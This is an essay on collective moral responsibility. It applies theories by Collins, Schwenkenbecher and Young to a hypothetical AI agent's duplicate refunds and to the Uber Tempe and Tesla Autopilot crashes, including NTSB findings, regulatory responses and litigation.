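Critics have mostly attacked the third step. Stanley Bates replied that the groups in Held's examples do have an informal decision procedure, since the strangers can discuss what to do. David Copp, writing about a similar view held by Larry May, argued that a group cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has the features it would need to act. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports both objections and offers a compromise. He imagines a person trapped under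 a girder that any two people could lift. Every pair who did not lift it has the same causal role in the death, but it would be unjust to blame two people who knew nothing about it. Petersson thinks that a group can be blamed for an omission only if its members saw themselves as part of a unit that could act and this attitude helps to explain their behaviour. Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, argues instead that strangers can be blamed for failing to team up if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together.

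Torbjörn Tännsjö defends a much broader view by comparing collective responsibility with strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of fault. Petersson answers that strict liability exists mainly to compensate people and prevent harm. The comparison may show that penalising a group is worthwhile, but not that the group did wrong. In a supply chain, for example, a legislature could make all four firms pay for double refunds to encourage cooperation, without claiming that they had jointly failed in a moral duty.

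Scholars also disagree about what group responsibility means for the members. Held (1998) wrote that the responsibility of a random gathering is distributed among the people in it. Radenovic (2024) calls this wording careless, because people who calmly watch someone drown do not divide the responsibility between them. If they did, each bystander's share would shrink as the crowd grew.

Under Held's argument, the four firms are not responsible at first. None of them knows about the repeated refunds, so no action is obvious and there is no apparent need to organise. If the shop's accountant finds pairs of identical refunds and writes to the other three firms, all four then know enough to be responsible for failing to discuss a repair, even if they disagree about which repair is best. The drawback is that a firm could delay the duty by not looking for problems, unless it also has a duty to look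 for them.

### A duty to organise or a duty held together

Stephanie Collins agrees that unorganised people may have to organise, but denies that they have any duty as a group until they do. *The Tripartite Model*, the first chapter of her book *Group Duties* (2019), distinguishes collectives, coalitions and combinations. A collective has a decision-making procedure that it operates more or less rationally and that can take moral considerations into account. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it, as environmentalists do. Any other set of agents is a combination.

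Collins thinks that only collectives can have duties of their own. A duty is something to reason from when deciding what to do, and the other kinds of group do not make decisions. To form a collective, members must satisfy three conditions:

- Each member is committed, at least tacitly, to abide by the results of the procedure.
- The group's decisions derive from what members say and do, but the group reaches them in a different way from any member deciding alone.
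- Carrying out the decisions requires actions by members that also count as actions of the group.

These conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Three friends on a beach meet them all if they talk until they agree on a place for lunch. Collins says that companies that fix prices together may also form a collective, so separate firms can organise themselves when they expect to profit.

Members of a group that is not a collective may still have what Collins calls coordination duties. According to a review of *Group Duties*, each member must respond to the others with the aim of producing the outcome or forming a collective that can produce it. These duties apply when no other group is better able to meet the need.

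Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, objects that this approach makes no one responsible for the outcome itself. She describes a real accident in which passers-by together lifted a burning car off a trapped motorcyclist. No individual had a duty to free him, because nobody could have lifted the car alone. If each person had only a duty to contribute, then the duty to free him belonged to no one. Schwenkenbecher concludes that the passers-by held that duty jointly, much as two people play a duet, which does not require treating the group as a separate entity.

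Schwenkenbecher's example of a heavy table shows what the joint duty adds. Lifting the table takes two people and a third would get in the way, but three are available. It would be wrong to say that all three must lift, and arbitrary to name two of them. She argues that all three jointly have the duty to get the table lifted, and from it they can work out who should lift and who should stand clear.

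Schwenkenbecher (2023), in *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium*, gives three conditions for a joint duty: the agents can solve a morally significant problem together but not individually, conscientious thought leads enough of them to believe that some joint option is best, and enough of them can work out what each should do. She adds that bystanders cannot excuse themselves by pointing to each other's inaction, because each should signal willingness and try to get the others to act.

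Bill Wringe goes further in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2018) and argues that an unorganised group can itself have a duty. The usual objection is that "ought" implies "can", and only agents can do things. Wringe replies that several people can do something together without forming an agent. He imagines a leaking boat close to shore. The crew can save the passengers who cannot swim, but only if those who can swim jump out, and one person jumping is not enough. Wringe allows that the passengers may have to organise, as Collins proposes, if there is time. If there isn't, he argues that the swimmers must jump anyway, and that the passengers' lack of a decision procedure would be no excuse if the others drowned.

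In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins (2022) accepts that unorganised groups have abilities but denies that they have obligations, at least if they are as large as humanity. She argues that obligations, unlike abilities, have to guide action. *Distributing Collective Obligation* offers conditions that a small group might meet: each member ought to be ready to do its part, and their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act.

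### What the four firms would have to do

The four firms are not a collective. Each has contracts with one or two of the others, but none has agreed to follow a joint decision. They are probably not a coalition either. Collins requires a coalition to have a goal that members can share without referring to themselves, and she excludes bankers because each may want only their own bank to survive. The shop and the integrator also have separate goals, since the shop wants to stop losing money and the integrator wants to keep its customer. So the firms are a combination, and each has to decide what to do based on what it expects from the others.

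Collins's coordination duties would then work like this:

1. The shop tells the other firms about the double refunds.
2. The integrator asks the payment service whether it would recognise a fixed reference number for each refund.
3. If the payment service agrees, both firms make the change, and the developer helps to test how the model behaves after a timeout.
4. If the payment service does not answer, the integrator does what it can alone, for example by making the tool report "outcome unknown" and refer the order to the shop's staff.
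5. If the firms set up a working group with an agreed way of making decisions, that group can have the duty to prevent repeats. Each firm must then use its position in the group to help fulfil it.

Schwenkenbecher's first step is to decide whether the problem needs several firms at all. If the problem is only this shop's losses, the shop can solve it alone by requiring staff approval for any second refund, and her first condition fails. The fixed reference number needs two firms, because the integrator must send it and the payment service must check it. Those two could hold a joint duty. The developer and the shop would be more like the third person at the table, who should stay out of the way unless the others need help.

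Her second condition is hard to meet because the firms know different things and may not all think the reference number is best. But Schwenkenbecher includes a duty to look for evidence, and *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle* (Schwenkenbecher, 2021) says agents with a joint duty may be responsible for coordinating the work and producing the shared knowledge it requires. The integrator and the payment service would therefore have to compare their records before choosing a repair. Once they agree, the third condition is easy to meet, since their engineers know how to divide the work. She thinks members of a small group who can talk directly may also have to make up for each other's failures.

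Wringe's boat example is most relevant in an emergency. If the agent starts repeating hundreds of refunds in one afternoon, the shop can withdraw its permission to pay and the payment service can block its requests, without waiting for a meeting. Wringe could say that the firms have a duty to stop the losses and that these actions follow from it. Collins would probably recommend the same actions. Their advice would be even closer over several months, when the firms have time to organise.

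The theories differ more when every firm has made an effort and the refunds continue. The integrator may have written twice to the payment service, received a reply and changed its own tool, while other integrators' agents keep making duplicate payments. For Collins, each firm may have done its duty. Schwenkenbecher can say that the joint duty remains unfulfilled, so the firms have to keep trying. Her approach better meets the test of completeness, because the duty still belongs to someone. In practice, though, a joint duty will achieve little until somebody turns it into tasks for particular firms.

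### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young developed a way to divide such tasks among people who share responsibility for a large social problem. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she argues that obligations of justice come from social structures, so they can extend beyond a single political community. Her main example is clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, brands, retailers and contractors may all follow the accepted rules of trade while their combined actions help keep factory workers in terrible conditions. Looking for a culprit would miss most of the people whose conduct sustains the system. Under Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to the system shares responsibility for changing it, which they can do only by acting together.

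No contributor has to do everything, however. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* lists Young's four criteria for deciding what different contributors should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

| Criterion | Who should do more | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Those with most influence over the process | The payment service, whose rules affect every integrator |
| Privilege | Those who benefit and can afford to change | The shop, if the agent saves it a lot in wages |
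| Interest | Those with most to gain from reform, including victims | The shop, which loses the money |
| Collective ability | Those who can act through an existing organisation | Any firm that belongs to a trade or standards body |

Power and privilege resemble the capacity and benefit rules for choosing a single party, but interest and collective ability add new considerations. Interest gives the shop a role even though it is the victim, because it has the best reason to keep pressing for a repair. Collective ability gives a larger role to firms that already meet in some organisation, since they do not have to create one. Young's theory concerns serious injustice, so it applies to double refunds only by analogy. It would fit better if faulty agents regularly stopped welfare payments to poor families.

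Young separated this responsibility from blame. Contributors must help to change an unjust structure, but they are not guilty merely because they took part in it. Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, the book Young was working on when she died in 2006. Suppose a person has a responsibility to act this year and does nothing. If responsibility only looks forward, nobody can blame her next year for that failure. She has a new responsibility instead, which she can neglect in the same way. Nussbaum thought that once the time for acting has passed, the person is guilty of having failed to act. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises the related worry that Young's model plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

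Young answered that we can criticise people who do too little without blaming them. She feared that blame makes people defensive and distracts them from working together. Her advice may suit a political movement, but it is less convincing for companies. If the payment service promises to support reference numbers by March and has done nothing by June, it has broken a specific commitment, and it can easily ignore mild criticism. One can accept Nussbaum's objection and keep most of Young's theory by blaming firms for neglecting their share of the repair, but not for having been part of the chain.

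Critics also complain that the model is too vague to guide anyone. The criteria suggest that the payment service should do a lot, but don't specify whether it should change its software, warn its customers or pay for research. Young deliberately left such choices open because she thought the people involved should settle them through political discussion. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown makes the theory more definite by arguing that individuals have a responsibility to take part in global civil society. A comparable duty for the four firms would be to join a body that sets rules for agents and help write those rules.

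### A shared body for AI agents

One such body is the Agentic AI Foundation, which the non-profit Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. Its founding projects included the AI company Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. Early members included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The foundation brings together model developers and infrastructure providers, but a small online shop is unlikely to join.

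The protocol already deals with a version of the refund problem. Since March 2025, the maker of a tool has been able to label it as safe to repeat, meaning a second identical call has no further effect. Software that runs an agent can check this label before repeating a call. But the label is optional, and the specification describes it as a hint that software should not rely on unless the tool comes from a trusted maker. An integrator could also mistakenly apply the label to a refund tool that pays again on a second call.

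The foundation meets Collins's three conditions for some purposes. Its governing board decides on budgets, new members and new projects. Members agree to accept those decisions when they join, the board reaches them by its own procedure, and members help carry them out by paying fees and sending representatives. But the board does not control the protocol's technical content, because each project kept that power for itself. The protocol's maintainers have their own process for considering proposals, so they too seem to be a collective on Collins's permissive account. They could have a duty to write a stricter rule about repeated payments.

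Neither the board nor the maintainers can make companies follow such a rule. Joining the foundation does not commit a company to using every feature of the protocol in its products. Collins's first condition therefore fails for the most important decision in the refund case, which is whether the integrator and the payment service both adopt the check. The foundation can be responsible for writing the rule, but each company decides whether to apply it.

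The large payment card companies have gone further by setting up a council to write security standards and using contracts with shops' banks to make the shops follow them. A similar arrangement could require payment services to refuse agents' refund requests that lack a fixed reference number. Small shops would have little say in the rule, so they would hardly be members of a collective in Collins's sense, but they would know from their contracts what they had to do.

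## The fatal Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with an experimental automated driving system and was testing on public roads. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over in an emergency.

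### An investigation that assigns no blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It does not assign fault. Its investigations have no opposing sides, and a federal statute forbids the use of its accident reports in civil claims for damages, so companies have less to fear from explaining their mistakes. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department all formally took part in the Tempe investigation. Uber gave investigators its recordings of the trip, and Volvo ran simulations of the crash.

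The Board cannot enforce its recommendations, however. The federal Department of Transportation must respond to them in writing but need not carry them out, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation.

### The last six seconds

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

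| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
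| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay before any braking begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
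| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it tracked their movements while continuing to classify them as a pedestrian, and it never did this for Herzberg.

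Uber's engineers deliberately built in the delay because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began. If braking within the limit could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked as hard as the limit allowed. Otherwise, it only sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

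Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

### Who contributed what

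Uber's unit was the developer, integrator and deployer all at once, so many of the decisions that mattered were made inside one organisation. The NTSB described these contributions:

- Uber's unit designed the software, switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked what operators were doing. It had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without any experience of safety management.
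- Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. It enabled Uber to design the test car so that these systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.
- Vasquez watched a show while she was supposed to be watching the road, although Uber banned operators from using phones.
- Arizona let companies test automated cars without submitting a safety plan, provided that somebody was in the car.
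- Herzberg crossed at night, away from a crosswalk, and had enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also had a part. It invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. Traditionally, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but a test car driven partly by software and partly by a person does not fit neatly into either category.

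### Watching the operator

Uber had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. The company told investigators that managers spot-checked the recordings, but it could not show how often. It acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

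Reviewing the recordings was therefore an assigned task that was neglected, but nobody was assigned to watch the operator during the drive. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. That person was not formally responsible for supervising the driver, but would surely have noticed a television show. Uber then gave operators a tablet that simplified the record-keeping and merged the two jobs, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The change removed an informal safeguard that nobody was assigned to replace. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

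Uber had enough information before the crash to know that an operator working alone might stop watching the road. Decades of research had shown that people are poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable because they stop expecting it to fail. The Board calls this automation complacency, and had already found overreliance on automation in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash. Uber also had its own 18 cases.

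### Backup braking

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. No federal standard required cars to have automatic emergency braking, so disabling it broke no rule.

On paper, the operator was responsible for backup braking, but she was likely to be inattentive in just the situations that required it. Nobody was responsible for providing an automatic backup in case she failed to brake. Uber's software could brake by itself, but within tighter limits than Volvo's and only after the delay.

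Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it, without driver input.

These results favour Volvo, which ran the simulation. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system was designed to detect pedestrians when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, roughly its speed when the braking would have begun. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's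 system would therefore probably have at least made the crash much less severe.

After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. Like the fixed reference number in the refund case, this repair required one firm to make changes and another to cooperate. Uber had more reason than Volvo to start that work, because it had removed the protection and was running the tests.

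### The Board's findings and what followed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing failures by Uber's unit: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

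The Board made six recommendations. The outcomes below come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* web page and NHTSA's records.

| Addressee | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require everyone testing automated driving on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Declined in 2020, still open in June 2026 |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these reports and determine whether the safeguards are appropriate, including the monitoring of operators | Declined in 2020, still open in June 2026 |
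| Arizona | Require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | No closing date listed |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No closing date listed |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the two measures recommended to Arizona | Closed in December 2020 |
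| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the unit |

A recommendation can be closed without being carried out, but Uber made substantial changes, most of them before the Board published its findings. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove no faster than 25 mph. Each car again carried two employees. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and had the software keep track of an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also created a separate safety department under an experienced manager. In Uber's own simulation, a newer version of the software braked more than four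 seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

Someone at Uber thus became responsible for each of the missing safeguards, but extending them to other companies depended on the regulators. NHTSA (2020) told the Board that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate safety reports, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, but still listed both recommendations as open in June 2026. Its caution has some basis, because requiring reports achieves little if nobody can tell a good one from a bad one. But the Board had asked for a judgement about test safeguards, such as whether someone checks on the operator, and this doesn't require a complete method for measuring the safety of driving software.

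Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. When the Board published its report 20 months later, other companies could still test in the state just as Uber had. Pennsylvania's transport department had published guidance in July 2018, without a recommendation addressed to the state, and officials said the crash had strongly influenced it. Under the guidance, a company testing above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a single operator. The testing permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state obtained one, and the department asked every applicant for more information before approving it.

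### The prosecution of the operator

Prosecutors dealt with Uber and Vasquez separately. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She referred to a thorough review of the evidence but gave no further explanation. Her decision came eight months before the Board's final report. She returned the case to the local office and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

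Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least one year, according to ABC15, a local television station. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), but Vasquez, the employee closest to the crash, was the only person convicted.

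### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are blamed when an automated system fails even though they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

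One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane and failed to recover. News reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the aircraft's confusing controls or the manufacturer, which had known about the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the blame comes partly from how the system is set up. The autopilot counted as working correctly as long as it handed control to the pilots in the approved way, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

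Some of this applies to Tempe. Uber's software reported no faults and withheld braking as its designers intended, so Vasquez was the only part of the system that had visibly departed from instructions. Elish, writing before the Board's final report, notes how quickly public attention turned to Vasquez. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

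The condition of limited control is harder to meet here, because Vasquez could see the road, had time to brake and was breaking a rule she knew, whereas the Air France pilots were struggling to save their plane with misleading information. The Board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but deciding to watch television is different from losing concentration. The 18 earlier violations show that Uber should have expected such behaviour, which adds to the company's responsibility without removing hers.

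The Board also saw causes beyond the operator. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the conduct of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem" (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019). Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg attributed complacency to Uber's managers as well, who had dropped the second employee because the tests were going well.

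The term therefore only partly fits the criminal outcome, and it fits the investigation even less. Vasquez deserved some blame, but she was the only person convicted for a failure that also depended on decisions by managers and engineers. Her conviction may have made other operators more careful, but it did not require any company to put a second person in the car.

### The theory behind the recommendations

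The Board's choice of recipients for its recommendations mostly fits the capacity rule, with legal authority as the relevant capacity. NHTSA could set a requirement for the whole country, and Arizona could refuse permission to test. Causal contribution explains the choice less well. Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause, but she received no recommendation. NHTSA received two, although the Board had not listed it among the contributing factors. Volvo received none, probably because its emergency braking was already back in use.

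The recommendations also partly follow Thompson's advice that an inquiry should name overseers. The group of experts proposed for Arizona would have examined test plans on a continuing basis. But the Board did not identify the managers who had removed the second employee or explain in detail how they made that decision. Its recommendations were still specific, which suggests that tracing decisions to a company can sometimes be enough for redesign.

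Young's social connection model is the closest match among the group theories. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) states that Tempe showed the need for developers, operators and government agencies to play "comprehensive and cooperative roles". The Board gave parties different tasks according to their power. It used the administrators' association because the association could already reach every state, much as Young's criterion of collective ability would recommend.

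The recommendations do not amount to a joint duty in Schwenkenbecher's sense, because each addressee could complete its own item without the others and none had to step in if another refused. The Board offered a partial substitute by asking states to review test plans while federal standards were missing, but this left the task with the same state governments that had been free to ignore it before the crash.

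## Tesla Autopilot, its safety recommendations and a jury's division of fault

Uber's operator was an employee testing an experimental car. Tesla sells Autopilot to the public, so the person who must watch the road is a customer whose driving no manager can check. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, while the driver must stay attentive and take over when necessary. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. Tesla is both developer and integrator, and the driver, like a deployer, decides when and where to switch the system on.

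Tesla intended Autopilot's steering function for roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but it also worked on many others. Restricting it to the intended roads was a specific safety task that Tesla could have built into the software. For years, however, Tesla and the federal regulator treated the choice of road as the driver's job.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer and its driver died. Autopilot was not designed to recognise crossing traffic and did not brake. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's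 failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

According to the owner's manual, the steering function was for roads with entry and exit ramps. The highway near Williston where the driver died had ordinary junctions, but he could still use Autopilot there. The software sorted roads into types using satellite positioning and commercial map data. It limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit on roads without a central divider, but would have allowed 90 mph on this highway. Tesla therefore had much of the information it needed to make Autopilot unavailable on unsuitable roads, but used it only to cap the speed.

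Board member Christopher Hart argued that a warning in the manual was no substitute for such a limit, because very few owners read the manual and those who do may forget or ignore it. Some owners will also test how far they can push an impressive machine.

In September 2017, the Board asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to build in safeguards that would confine their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked the regulator, NHTSA, to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so, and asked two trade associations to tell their other members why the limits mattered. The Board had no power to compel any of them to accept these responsibilities.

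### The carmakers' replies

The other five carmakers replied and described what they were doing, but Tesla had sent no official response four years later, according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* (2021). Recipients normally answer within 90 days. A Board spokesman told Transport Topics that Tesla had been in regular contact with crash investigators, but that this did not replace a formal reply (*Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*).

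In February 2021, the Board still listed the recommendation as open for all six companies, rating Tesla's response unacceptable and the others' acceptable.

In September 2016, before the Board published its report, Tesla released a software update that shortened the time a driver could keep both hands off the wheel before a warning and made that time depend on the type of road. After three warnings, the steering function switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But a driver could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

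Tesla justified not going further by telling the Board that such limits did not apply to driver assistance "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", as the NTSB reported in its 2021 comments to the regulator. If the driver is in charge of the car, deciding where to use its features seems to be part of the driver's job, as it is with ordinary cruise control. The argument would be stronger if drivers knew the system's limits, and the Board found that the Williston driver had not understood them. Tesla also pointed to its own data showing that drivers crashed less often while using Autopilot, but an overall average is weak evidence of safety on roads the system was not designed for.

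### Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, was driving a Tesla Model X to work through Mountain View, California. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing Huang. He had told relatives that Autopilot had veered towards the same spot before, and the car's data confirmed it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was Autopilot's limitations together with Huang's failure to respond. The Board thought a phone game had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on the system. It also criticised Tesla for checking drivers' attention by measuring pressure on the steering wheel.

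Another car had damaged the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and California's transport agency had not repaired it. Investigators said Huang would probably have survived if the agency had, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020). Limiting Autopilot to certain types of road might not have helped him, since he was on a multi-lane highway with ramps. The Board nevertheless used the case to review all its Autopilot investigations. It noted that Tesla had not acted on the 2017 recommendation, and called NHTSA's approach of waiting for problems to occur "misguided". It asked NHTSA to determine whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk and, if so, to make Tesla correct it.

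Tesla disputed the Board's authority as well as its findings. The Board removed the company as a participant in its investigation for releasing information about the crash, but Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that NHTSA regulates cars and that the Board is only an advisory body. He was right about the law, so the recommendation depended heavily on NHTSA.

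In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. This time the Board listed NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method among the contributing factors. The Board had asked for that method after the Williston crash, so it was now finding that an unfulfilled recommendation had contributed to a later death.

### The regulator declines, then acts

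NHTSA (2020) replied that verifying the limits would be complex, expensive, possibly impractical and unlikely to change the technology. The proper conditions for using a system include speed, weather, light and traffic as well as road type. Each manufacturer's system works differently and changes with software updates. Federal standards must be objective and practicable. NHTSA added that a system that works only on mapped roads is hard to test on a closed track. It repeated that drivers using Level 2 systems must remain fully engaged, and said it saw no need for a defect investigation of Autopilot.

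These are serious objections to a single test covering every condition, but they are less persuasive against a simple rule about road types, because Tesla's software had distinguished between roads since at least 2016.

NHTSA changed course in August 2021 and opened an investigation. It cited 12 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or cruise control had hit parked emergency vehicles, as Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall more than two million cars. It conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although AgriNews (2023) reported that the company disagreed with the regulator's conclusion. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and further checks when a driver used the steering function away from controlled-access roads.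 By January 2026, Tesla had updated about 99 per cent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

The recall came more than six years after the Board's request, and the extra checks it added are weaker than preventing the system from running on roads it wasn't designed for. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Still, the recall brought about a change that the recommendation had not, because NHTSA had the legal power to force a recall.

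### The Key Largo crash and the jury's verdict

While the regulator and the Board disagreed, another crash led to a lawsuit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. Electrek reported that the car went past a flashing red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the road. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami.

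The evidence against McGee was strong. He was pressing the accelerator while he searched for the phone, which overrode the car's own control of its speed. The evidence against Tesla concerned what the car could have done. Its system had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it lacked three features:

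- a limit that would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Florida courts can judge a design by asking whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In either case, they apply the technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product.

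The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other industry groups in support of Tesla, argues that the three features were not customary in 2019 and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane can cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. That objection has some force against the third feature, but less against the first, which the Board had requested 19 months before the crash, or the second, since Cadillac had already fitted a driver-facing camera to a 2018 model.

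Causation is harder to judge. Without Autopilot, McGee would have had to steer the car himself, and he might have left the phone on the floor. But people also reach for phones in cars that have no automation.

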